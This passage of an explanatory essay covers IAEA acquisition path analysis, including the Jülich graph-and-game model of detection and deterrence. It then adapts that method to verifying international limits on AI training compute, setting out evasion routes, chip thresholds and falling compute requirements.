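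Inspectors would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting at least one step, although their chance of detecting any particular step is no more than 50%. They could reach the same figure by concentrating on one step and detecting it 80% of the time. The best choice depends on what each safeguard costs and how many other paths include the same step. The combined figure is too high if the chances are linked, for example because inspectors rely on the same false declaration at every step.

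Undeclared steps now have performance targets too. The agency works toward these targets through visits under an additional protocol and analysis at its headquarters. The targets also determine how often it reassesses a state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. This makes the effort easier to plan and compare, but a reassessment schedule does not measure the chance of finding a secret plant.

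The change has had little effect on the number of inspections. For almost all the states with plans under the refined method, the expected average number of verifications per year stayed the same or fell, while a few needed a limited increase. The agency had to work within its existing resources, so it mainly changed where inspectors focus within each state.

By the end of June 2025, the agency had used the refined method to develop or update plans for 45 states, up from 30 at the end of 2023. These 45 are among the states with tailored plans, which already numbered 132 at the end of 2019. All 45 have the broader conclusion. The agency had drawn that conclusion for 75 states by June 2026, according to an EU statement to the Board of Governors (EU, 2026).

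### Whether tailored plans discriminate

Tailored plans replaced a single rule for every state, and the agency has had to defend them since 2012. That September, its General Conference, the annual meeting of member states, asked for a report on the State-level concept. The first report led to more questions, so in November 2013 the agency invited written comments. It received 18 responses, including from Brazil, India, Iran, Russia and the United States, and held six technical meetings in 2014. Governments asked about the concept's legal basis, the State-specific factors, the information the agency uses and how it sets inspection effort.

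The case against tailored plans is that states with the same obligations should face the same inspections. Under the Criteria, inspection effort depended largely on the type of facility and material. Under a tailored plan, officials also assess what a state could build and how well it cooperates, and political preferences could influence their assessments. Some of their information may come from a rival government's intelligence services. A state that suspects unfair treatment cannot easily check, because the plans are internal and the agency discusses only the relevant parts with the state concerned.

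The agency's Secretariat replies that fairness requires the same procedure for all states with the same type of agreement. It says the six factors are factual and exclude political considerations. It adds that comprehensive agreements require it to consider the characteristics of a state's fuel cycle when planning routine inspections, so the system has always allowed for some differences between states. Information from third parties is a very small part of what it uses, and its staff have judged some of that information not credible. In 2014 the Secretariat promised not to shift effort from one group of states to another. The 2025 report describes the aim as being able to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

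Effort was already uneven when the Secretariat made that promise. In 2014, the 53 states with tailored plans held 75% of all safeguarded material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2% of the material and accounted for more than 20% of the budget, so the agency spent about 15 times as much per unit of material on the second group as on the first. This does not prove discrimination, because the amount of material is a poor guide to the work required. An enrichment plant, for example, needs closer attention than a spent fuel pond. But the gap shows why a government might care more about the inspections it receives than about whether the procedure is uniform.

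The Secretariat's reply answers the charge of arbitrary treatment well, and standard times and shared software have strengthened it. It is less persuasive to a government that objects to any difference in inspection burden, because the method exists to produce such differences.

Opposition appears to have eased. In its 2024 safeguards resolution, the General Conference welcomed the clarifications in the second report. Brazil and Russia, which had sent written comments on the first report, were among the countries that supported the work on the standard times. The EU endorsed the State-level concept again in June 2026 and asked for more information as the agency develops it.

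The agency has not yet extended the refined method to the states where disagreement is most likely. In 2025 it was still adapting the method for states without the broader conclusion, including those with no additional protocol. The agency has less assurance about undeclared activities in these states, so its plans for them will depend more on the clandestine steps it finds hardest to assess.

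## The graph and game model of acquisition paths

The IAEA relies on judgement and internal instructions to decide how much detection a path needs. Researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and several consultants have proposed a way to calculate it. Listner, Canty and colleagues presented the method in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* at an IAEA symposium in 2014. They draw a state's options as a network, list every path through it and then model inspection as a game between the state and the inspectorate.

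The graph and game model is a research proposal, not the IAEA's own procedure. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek et al., 2016) traces it to a request from the IAEA's Member State Support Programme, through which governments fund safeguards research. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, El Gebaly et al., 2014), presented at the 2014 symposium, described the guide that IAEA staff were using. The guide covers how to list and time paths and does not involve a game. The Jülich group's software was still a prototype in 2018, when *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* presented a working draft of an improved version.

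### Drawing the network

Each node in the network is a form of material, such as spent fuel or highly enriched uranium. Each edge is a process that leads from one form to another. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) compares this to planning a journey, with nodes as locations, edges as streets and the weight of an edge as the distance.

Every path starts at a node called "Origin". The first edge is a diversion or an undeclared import, and any later edges are misuse of a declared facility or processing at a clandestine one. Several edges can connect the same two nodes, because a state might be able to reprocess fuel in either a declared plant or a clandestine one.

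Analysts begin with a general network based on the Physical Model and remove the edges that don't apply to the state. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, for example, they remove the edges for misusing one. They keep the edge for secret enrichment in every state's network, however hard it would be.

Experts then grade each edge from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The weight *w* of the edge is the average:

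w = (difficulty + time + cost) / 3

These three measures come from the Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that cooperate on new reactor designs. Jeong and Lee's *Comparative Analysis of Acquisition/Diversion Path Analysis Methodologies for Safeguards-by-Design Implementation* lists the forum's other three as material type, detection probability and efficient use of inspection resources. The Jülich group leaves detection out of the grades, which describe how attractive a process would be if nobody were inspecting.

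A computer program lists the paths with a depth-first search. It starts at the origin and follows one edge after another until it reaches weapons-usable material, then records the path. It goes back to the last node with an untried edge, follows that edge and continues until it has tried them all. The length *l* of a path is the sum of its edge weights:

l = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The program sorts the paths by length, with the shortest and most attractive first. It keeps the long ones too, because a state might choose a difficult path if inspectors were ignoring it. The list grows quickly. A path with five processing steps has 2⁵ = 32 versions if the state could do each step in either a declared or a secret facility.

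The weights are easy to calculate but can mislead. A process graded 3 for difficulty and 0 for time and cost has a weight of 1, the same as a process graded 1 on all three, even if the state cannot carry out the first. A path's length also depends on how finely analysts divide the work. Splitting a step with a weight of 1 into two steps that each have a weight of 1 makes the path longer, although the state's task is the same. Jeong and Lee consider all the methods they compared, including the Generation IV one, inherently subjective because the methods depend on expert judgement and assumed scenarios.

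### The chance of missing a whole path

The inspectorate's options are combinations of technical objectives. For each objective, analysts estimate the cost and the non-detection probability β at every step it covers. The non-detection probability for a whole path is the product of these values over all its steps and all the objectives in the combination:

β(path) = β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ

If two objectives cover the same step, both values go into the product. A step that no objective covers has a β of 1, so it leaves the product unchanged.

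Take a path in which a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses it in a declared hot cell and converts the plutonium to metal in a secret workshop. The grades and probabilities here are invented:

| Step | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight | Chance that inspectors miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Reprocess it in the hot cell | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| Convert the plutonium in secret | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.9 |
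| Whole path | | 3.0 | 0.09 |

Inspectors would miss the whole path only 9% of the time, although they would nearly always miss the last step.

This formula, like the earlier estimate for a three-step path, assumes that the misses are independent. The assumption matters most on long paths, where many weak checks can appear to add up to a strong one. If inspectors miss each of eight steps 80% of the time, the chance that they miss all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, which implies an 83% chance of detecting at least one. But if a single false declaration misled them at every step, the real chance would be closer to 20%.

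### When a violation is worth the risk

In the game, the state either complies or follows one of the paths, and the inspectorate either raises an alarm or doesn't. Each outcome has a payoff for both players:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspectorate 0 | State −f, inspectorate −e |
| State follows a path | State d, inspectorate −c | State −b, inspectorate −a |

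The state's best outcome is to succeed unnoticed, which is worth *d*. Its worst is to be caught, when it loses *b*, and it loses a smaller amount, *f*, from a false alarm. The inspectorate loses most from an undetected violation (*c*), less from a detected one (*a*), and less still from a false alarm (*e*). Analysts can choose *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* and *f* freely as long as they keep this order.

The value of success depends on the length of the path:

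d = l₁ / lᵢ

Here *l₁* is the length of the state's shortest path and *lᵢ* is the length of the path it takes. The shortest path has a *d* of 1, and longer paths have lower values. Suppose the state in the example could also import plutonium metal directly, in one step graded 2 for difficulty, time and cost. That path would have a length of 2 and be the state's shortest, so the three-step path would have a *d* of 2/3, or 0.667.

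The state's expected payoff from a violation is the value of success times the chance of being missed, minus the cost of being caught times the chance of being caught:

expected payoff = dβ − b(1 − β)

With β = 0.09, d = 0.667 and b = 1, this is 0.06 − 0.91, or about −0.85. If false alarms are ignored, compliance has a payoff of 0, so the state does better by complying. In general, a violation is deterred when its expected payoff is below zero:

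dβ − b(1 − β) < 0
β(b + d) < b
β < b / (b + d)

In the example, the limit is 1 / 1.667 = 0.6. Inspectors would need only a 40% chance of detecting the path, and they have a 91% chance.

But the state can choose any path, so the inspectorate has to deter all of them. If inspectors would miss the import of plutonium metal 80% of the time, that path has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The state would take it, and the good coverage of the three-step path would not matter.

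The limit also depends heavily on *b*, which nobody can measure. The Jülich group suggested deriving *b* from the IAEA's existing standard of 90% detection at the most sensitive facilities. If 90% is just enough to deter a state from its most attractive path, where *d* is 1, then *b* must be 1/9. The limit for the three-step path then falls from 0.6 to 1/7, or about 0.14. A β of 0.09 still deters the state, but only barely, since its expected payoff is about −0.04. If inspectors stopped checking the hot cell, β would rise to 0.45, which is below the limit if *b* is 1 but far above it if *b* is 1/9.

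Choosing *b* this way gives analysts consistent targets for all the paths. It doesn't show that a 90% chance of detection deters anyone, because the calculation is based on the assumption that it does.

False alarms make deterrence harder. If the inspectorate wrongly accuses a compliant state with probability α, compliance has an expected payoff of −fα instead of 0, and the limit becomes:

β < (b − fα) / (b + d)

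A state that expects to be accused even if it complies has less to lose by violating the agreement. With b = 1, f = 0.5 and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the limit in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.57.

Time affects the grade of each step, but the game assigns an alarm the same payoff whether it comes before or after the state obtains its material. The timeliness goals in the IAEA's Safeguards Criteria address that difference, and a user of this model would have to add something similar.

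### Equilibrium and effectiveness

An inspectorate with a limited budget can't pursue every objective all the time, and if it always pursues the same ones, the state can take a path they don't cover. Suppose two paths are equally attractive, each with a *d* of 1, and *b* is 2. Inspectors can afford to watch only one path, where they would miss a violation 10% of the time. If they always watch the first, the state takes the second and succeeds. If they pick a path at random with equal chances, β for each path is the average of 0.1 and 1, or 0.55. This is below the limit of 2/3, so the state complies.

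Listner and colleagues look for this kind of solution with a standard algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise its expected payoff by changing strategy alone. The inspectorate's strategy may be a random mix of several combinations of objectives.

They define the effectiveness *E* of the safeguards from the inspectorate's expected payoff at the equilibrium, *H*, after setting *c*, the cost of an undetected violation, to 1:

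E = 100% + H

If the state complies and there are no false alarms, *H* is 0 and effectiveness is 100%. If the state violates the agreement and has no chance of being caught, *H* is −1 and effectiveness is 0%. When the state follows a path despite some risk of detection, the formula reduces to:

E = (1 − a)(1 − β)

With *a* = 0.5 and β = 0.8, effectiveness is 10%, although inspectors have a 20% chance of catching the state. The score is lower because the inspectorate prefers compliance, so even a detected violation counts as a loss. Since analysts choose *a*, scores between 0% and 100% are useful mainly for comparing safeguards within one model.

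The researchers also use the game to find the cheapest strategy that deters every path in the model. They set a budget limit, calculate the equilibrium and raise the limit until the state complies.

### Tests on hypothetical states

In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015) tested the method on a hypothetical state with a complex civil fuel cycle. They entered the state's characteristics in a spreadsheet and used expert judgement for the grades, costs and detection probabilities. A Python program listed and ranked the paths, and found 2,060 plausible ones.

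The researchers selected 21 of these for the game. They set b = 1/9 and calculated the detection probability needed to deter each path. Four of the 21 show the range:

| Rank | Path | Length | d | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import highly enriched uranium | 2.33 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 5 | Divert low-enriched uranium and misuse the declared enrichment plant | 3.0 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 8 | Divert irradiated fuel and misuse a declared reprocessing plant | 3.67 | 0.64 | 85% |
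| 1,509 | Eight steps from raw uranium to reprocessed fuel, four of them clandestine | 12.0 | 0.19 | 64% |

The last path is about five times as long as the first, but the detection probability it needs is only modestly lower, at 64% instead of 90%. Because *b* is so low, the state has little to fear from being caught, so even an unattractive path needs substantial coverage. But an eight-step path gives inspectors more chances to notice something. If misses at each step were independent, inspectors could reach 64% overall with a fairly low chance of detection at each step.

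The group ran the game with different detection probabilities for clandestine activities, because earlier studies had shown that the results depended heavily on this number. One of those studies compared two hypothetical states with similar technical abilities. State A had an additional protocol and the broader conclusion, while State B had only a comprehensive safeguards agreement:

| | State A | State B |
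|---|---|---|
| Paths found | 1,041 | 814 |
| Assumed chance of detecting clandestine processing | 95% | 20% |
| Estimated cost of all possible safeguards | €5.9 million | €6.6 million |
| Result | State complies once the budget reaches €0.8 million | State violates even if inspectors use every safeguard |

For State A, the inspectorate chose at random among seven combinations of objectives. The smallest successful budget was less than a seventh of the cost of doing everything. State B chose a path to highly enriched uranium that ran mainly through secret facilities.

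The saving for State A depends on the assumed 95% chance of finding secret facilities. The researchers based that figure on the broader conclusion, allowing a 5% chance that it was wrong, rather than on a record of finding such facilities. If the real chance were much lower, an inspectorate that cut its budget on this advice could leave the state with an attractive path. The result for State B is more convincing because it doesn't require an exact number. When the chance of finding secret facilities is low, more inspections at declared sites do little to block a path that mostly avoids those sites.

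### Four ways to estimate detection of undeclared steps

When a step is undeclared, inspectors have nothing comparable to a store of plutonium to sample. A secret plant could be anywhere in the country, evidence of an undeclared import could be anywhere in the world, and analysts may not know which signs to look for. Listner and colleagues still argue for quantifying these steps, because an inspectorate otherwise has no clear way to justify spending money on them instead of on declared facilities. They offer four approaches as a starting point for discussion.

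The simplest approach is analogy, which borrows the detection probability for declared facilities. If inspectors miss 10% of violations at those facilities when they use every available safeguard, analysts assume that they also miss 10% outside them when they use every available method, such as open-source analysis. If they use only half the methods, the detection probability halves from 90% to 45%. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are practically impossible to validate. There is also little reason to expect the two figures to match, because one comes from sampling known items and the other from searching for unknown ones.

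**Bayesian.** The second approach models how analysts should update their beliefs when they receive new information. Let *A* be a secret activity, such as reprocessing, and *B* the information the inspectorate has. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the activity in light of that information:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / [P(B | A) P(A) + P(B | not A) P(not A)]

The inspectorate raises an alarm if the result is above a chosen threshold. Analysts can calculate β, the chance that a real violation would stay below the threshold, by checking every possible combination of information. The Physical Model's indicators can help estimate P(B | A), the chance of seeing a sign if the activity is taking place. Experts would have to estimate how often the same sign appears in states that comply.

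The difficulty is the prior, P(A), which is the activity's probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose a sign appears 60% of the time when a state is secretly reprocessing and 5% of the time when it isn't, and the alarm threshold is 50%. With a prior of 10%, seeing the sign raises the probability to 57%, so inspectors sound the alarm and miss only the 40% of violations that leave no sign. With a prior of 1%, seeing the sign raises the probability to only 11%, so they never sound the alarm and β is 100%. Listner and colleagues note that the IAEA would have to use the same prior for every state to avoid discrimination, although this would hardly be realistic.

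**Frequentist.** The third approach counts past cases:

β = undetected violations / (undetected violations + detected violations)

Counting past cases requires no theory of how detection works, but Baker's review of nuclear verification found only seven. Moving one from "detected" to "undetected" changes the estimate by 14 percentage points, and that choice can be debatable. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme, for example, but only after a war. The count also underestimates β because it leaves out violations that nobody has ever discovered.

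**Process.** The fourth approach divides the inspectorate's handling of information into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on the results. Analysts estimate the chance of an error at each stage and combine them:

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

Here the errors accumulate, because a failure at any one of the five stages loses the evidence. If each stage fails 10% of the time, the inspectorate misses 41% of violations. The calculation can show which stage most needs improvement, but it requires each stage's error rate, and Listner and colleagues say that some of these are hard to estimate. They also assume that errors at different stages are independent.

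The process approach seems the most useful for improving an inspectorate, and the Bayesian one makes its assumptions easiest to challenge. None of the four approaches gives a figure that an inspectorate could defend as a measurement, so it would be safer to run the game with a range of values and see whether the recommended safeguards change.

### Using the model for other treaties

*A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) extends the method beyond nuclear material to paths that end in clandestine weapons or another forbidden military capability. Stein and colleagues applied the method to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, using the text of the agreement and open sources. They judged it useful for path analysis and identified possible improvements.

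Allen and colleagues describe a November 2014 exercise that tested path analysis on an imaginary treaty between two nuclear-armed states. The treaty required each state to cap its arsenal and deploy no more than 500 warheads. On one path, a state loaded declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, which raised its deployed total to 660. The warheads and aircraft were legal while they stayed in reserve, so the state could break the treaty without making or hiding anything new.

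The participants considered the grades for difficulty, time and cost broadly suitable, but noted that they would work differently for a nuclear-armed state. Deploying more warheads would not be technically difficult for a state with a full weapons industry, and much of the cost might already be in its budget. The state might prefer a fast path if it wanted to deploy many weapons quickly, or a slow one if it wanted to build up a secret stockpile.

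They could not calculate detection probabilities in advance, because the two states had not yet agreed on any verification measures. Allen and colleagues suggest using the paths to find where such measures would help most and then setting requirements for the technology. Negotiators can use the deterrence formula to quantify these requirements. Suppose β for a three-step path must be below 0.14, and inspectors would miss each of the first two steps half the time. If misses at the three steps are independent, they would miss both a quarter of the time, so β for the third step must be below about 0.57. Negotiators would therefore need a measure with at least a 43% chance of detecting that step.

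## Redrawing the analysis for AI training

As in the 2014 arms control exercise, analysts could list ways to cheat on an AI agreement before governments have settled how to verify it. The six routes below illustrate what they might list and are not an official classification.

### Six routes and their nuclear counterparts

| Route | Steps | Closest kind of nuclear step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden run on declared machines | Use a declared data centre for an undeclared training run above the limit | Misuse |
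| 2. Declared chips moved to a hidden site | Remove chips from a declared data centre, install them at a hidden site, train there | Diversion, then clandestine processing |
| 3. Chips left out of the opening declaration | Omit existing chips from the first declaration, keep them at a hidden site, train there | Clandestine processing |
| 4. Chips bought or smuggled from abroad | Obtain chips without declaring them, install them at a hidden site, train there | Undeclared import, then clandestine processing |
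| 5. Chips made in secret | Make chips at an undeclared plant, install them at a hidden site, train there | Clandestine processing |
| 6. Trained weights stolen or transferred | Obtain a model that someone else trained, then run it or train it further | Undeclared import |

Weights are the parameters of a trained model, so anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training.

Routes 2 to 5 differ in how the state gets its chips, but all four end with training at a hidden site. A state could also combine routes, for example by diverting 300 chips and smuggling in another 700 to equip a hidden site with 1,000. Inspectors who assessed the two quantities separately might consider each too small to matter.

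Some of the nuclear counterparts are only approximate. In route 3, the state neither removes anything it has declared nor imports anything, so its first step matches none of the four kinds in the nuclear analysis. That step is closer to an incomplete first declaration, such as North Korea's in 1992. Allen and colleagues list a similar way to cheat on a future weapons treaty, in which a state leaves warheads out of its baseline declaration. Route 6 resembles importing highly enriched uranium, because it skips all the production steps.

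A full analysis would need more than six routes. For example, a state could rent computing in a country outside the agreement. This is close to route 4, except that the chips never cross a border. The list also covers only specialised AI chips. Analysts would have to keep checking whether large numbers of consumer graphics cards could do the same work, or they might repeat the mistake of those who dismissed electromagnetic separation as obsolete.

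### Three tasks for a control regime

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, approach the problem from the inspectors' side. Their principle is that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime, such as a system of monitored data centres. They divide this into three sub-problems, which correspond to the six routes as follows:

| Sub-problem | Condition for success | Routes |
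|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored facility violates the agreement | 1, and the first step of 2 |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips that could contribute to a violation enter monitored facilities | The first steps of 4 and 5 |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Inspectors find all existing capacity above the limit and bring it under monitoring | 3, and the later steps of 2, 4 and 5 |

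The sub-problems depend on one another. If every new chip went into a monitored facility and stayed there, inspectors would have to search only for chips the state had hidden at the start, but they would have to keep searching if chips went missing later.

Route 6 doesn't appear in the table because all three sub-problems concern hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately limit their analysis to agreements that work by controlling chips. Even if such an agreement solved all three sub-problems, a state could still steal a model without being detected.

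The paper also sorts the measures in eight existing proposals by sub-problem. It finds that the proposals focus more on preventing escape than on the other two sub-problems. This resembles the IAEA's position before 1991.

### Where a route should end

The IAEA ends an acquisition path at weapons-usable metal. An AI agreement could end a route at the chips a state holds, the computing operations it performs, or the capability its model reaches.

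Ending the analysis at chips gives inspectors the most time to respond. A state would violate the agreement as soon as it had too many undeclared chips, whatever it had done with them. Just as the IAEA assumes that a state has already built the other parts of the bomb, inspectors would have to assume that the state already has the data, software and skilled staff. But this endpoint covers only routes 2 to 5, because in route 1 the chips are where they should be, and in route 6 the state may need very few.

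A limit on operations adds route 1 and is closer to what the agreement is meant to prevent. But operations leave no stockpile to weigh afterwards, so inspectors would need reliable records of what each chip had done. The limit may also miss the real concern. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can prove that a developer stayed below a certain number of operations, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the risk.

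Capability is the only one of the three endpoints that covers all six routes, but it is difficult to define. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

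An agreement could in principle set a maximum value for *C*, but a single number doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that included images. A model trained for one dangerous skill might therefore stay below the limit.

AI companies are discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's loss figures, but described drawbacks to using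 loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would miss capabilities gained in that stage.

Any capability test also requires inspectors to have the model, and a government that had trained one at a hidden site would not hand it over. Inspectors would do better to plan their work around chips, using a limit on training operations to determine how many chips matter. Capability tests on declared models could then show when that limit needed to change.

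### From chips to operations

The time a training run takes depends on the number of operations *L*, the number of chips *n* and the useful speed of each chip *r*:

t = L / (n × r)

Chips spend part of a real run waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable figure for an H100's useful work is 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its maximum. Ten thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The same formula gives these times for other sites:

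| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The limit therefore determines how small a hidden site can be and still matter. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in existing proposals, which differ by a factor of 1,000. The strictest is in the draft by Scher and colleagues described earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) suggests a higher limit. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) allow the largest runs.

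| Proposal | Prohibits runs above | Chips needed to reach the limit in one year | Chips needed in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 80 | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 800 | 160 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 80,000 | 16,000 |

Under the IAEA's five-year test, inspectors enforcing the strictest limit would have to consider a hidden site with 16 chips, while those enforcing the loosest could ignore any site with fewer than about 16,000. Inspectors enforcing the loosest limit might therefore drop a route that could supply only a few hundred smuggled chips, although it would be one of their main concerns under the strictest.

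The formula also shows how often inspectors would need to count declared chips. If 1,000 chips went missing, the state could reach 10^24 operations 29 days after it started using them, so a monthly count might come just too late. If 10,000 went missing, the state would need only three days. It would also need time to move and install the chips, which would give inspectors some margin. Even so, an AI inspectorate would need a timeliness goal that changed with the number of chips at risk, whereas the IAEA can set one goal for each type of material.

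### What breaks the comparison

A state needs more plutonium for every bomb it makes, but training doesn't use up chips. A hidden site that has completed one forbidden run can start another the next day, so the harm from failing to find it grows with time.

This also weakens the accounting that nuclear safeguards depend on. If a state removes plutonium from a store, the total no longer matches the records, but a state can use declared chips for a forbidden run and still have every chip in its rack when inspectors arrive. Counting chips can reveal route 2, but inspectors need evidence of what the chips did to detect route 1.

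Copying a developer's weights, as in route 6, is even harder to detect by accounting because the original stays where it was. Copying also makes violations difficult to reverse. Inspectors can seize plutonium and weigh it to confirm the amount, but they can't be sure they have found every copy of a model. One successful violation could also supply several other states with copies.

Permitted and forbidden work can also look much the same. An inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and most nuclear power stations use fuel well below weapons grade. But a training run just below the limit uses the same chips and software as one just above it. The same data centres may also serve customers or run scientific models.

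People who want AI companies to slow development voluntarily have had to define this boundary in detail. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies reduce the share of computing they spend on making AI more capable, from 66% to 20% in their example. Each company would log all its work by type and publish the totals. They argue that a determined company could get around basic logging, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

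The categories are also hard to define. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) describes a perfect classification as impossible because the boundaries are too fuzzy. It favors counting some harmless work as capabilities research over letting real capabilities research escape the limit. An international agreement could take the same approach, but the broader its definition, the more legitimate work inspectors would have to examine.

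Critics have raised similar objections to nuclear comparisons in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The objections it records include AI's wide range of uses, the difficulty of detecting something digital, and the large role of private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies would not carry over.

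That defence fits path analysis well. The method requires only that a violation have steps, some of which leave signs, and this is true of all six routes. The IAEA's numbers and accounting methods depend much more on the physical properties of nuclear material, so an AI inspectorate could not adopt them unchanged.

### The falling need for compute

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a weapon in ten years as it is now, but the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this decline for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times fewer operations, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

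More recent estimates are higher. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Ho and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the two rates have very different consequences:

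| Years from now | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Chips for a 290-day run | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year | Chips for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall below a limit of 10^24 operations after about two years and seven months. At the threefold rate, this would take a little over four years. A state could then train the model without breaking the limit.

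A falling compute requirement also changes which violations make sense, because a state may finish sooner by waiting. Sixteen chips need five years to perform 10^24 operations. If the requirement for a particular capability fell sixfold in a year, a state could wait that year and then finish in ten months. Very long runs at tiny sites are therefore less of a concern than the earlier table suggests, but short runs at those sites become more of a concern every year.

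Training current models may already take less computing than many proposals assume. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models available. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although computing remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

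Anthropic also favours a lower threshold for domestic regulation. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company had recommended 10^25 operations since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models. He also expected progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into algorithms. AP (2026) reported a possible sign of this, an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

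The disclosure led to a debate about whether agreements based on computing can work. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one user called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposals of this kind. The user had in mind a plan to publish new algorithms, which assumes that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

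Nesov's reply is reasonable, but if the requirement for those capabilities is also falling, it only delays the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think the important question is when each kind of enforcement stops working, which they call the enforcement breaking point. They expect the search for hidden capacity to reach it first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Enforcement is more durable for the other two sub-problems because inspectors track and monitor chips one by one, whatever the size of the cluster, although costs still rise as more actors become able to violate the agreement.

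Small sites may benefit less than the table suggests, because many new training methods help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In an invented example, a method barely improves the efficiency of a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Efficiency gains measured on the largest models may therefore shrink as a state tries to repeat the result with fewer operations.

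An AI inspectorate would still need to revise its list regularly. It could lower the limit and search for smaller sites, or keep the limit and accept that the limit covers less each year. A third option is to restrict the research that reduces the requirement, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying how far research bans could slow that decline.

### Which states the analysis would cover

The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which leaves out the states that matter most for an AI agreement. According to the IAEA's 2014 report, the United States, China and the other three nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead have voluntary offer agreements, under which the agency applies safeguards only at selected facilities.

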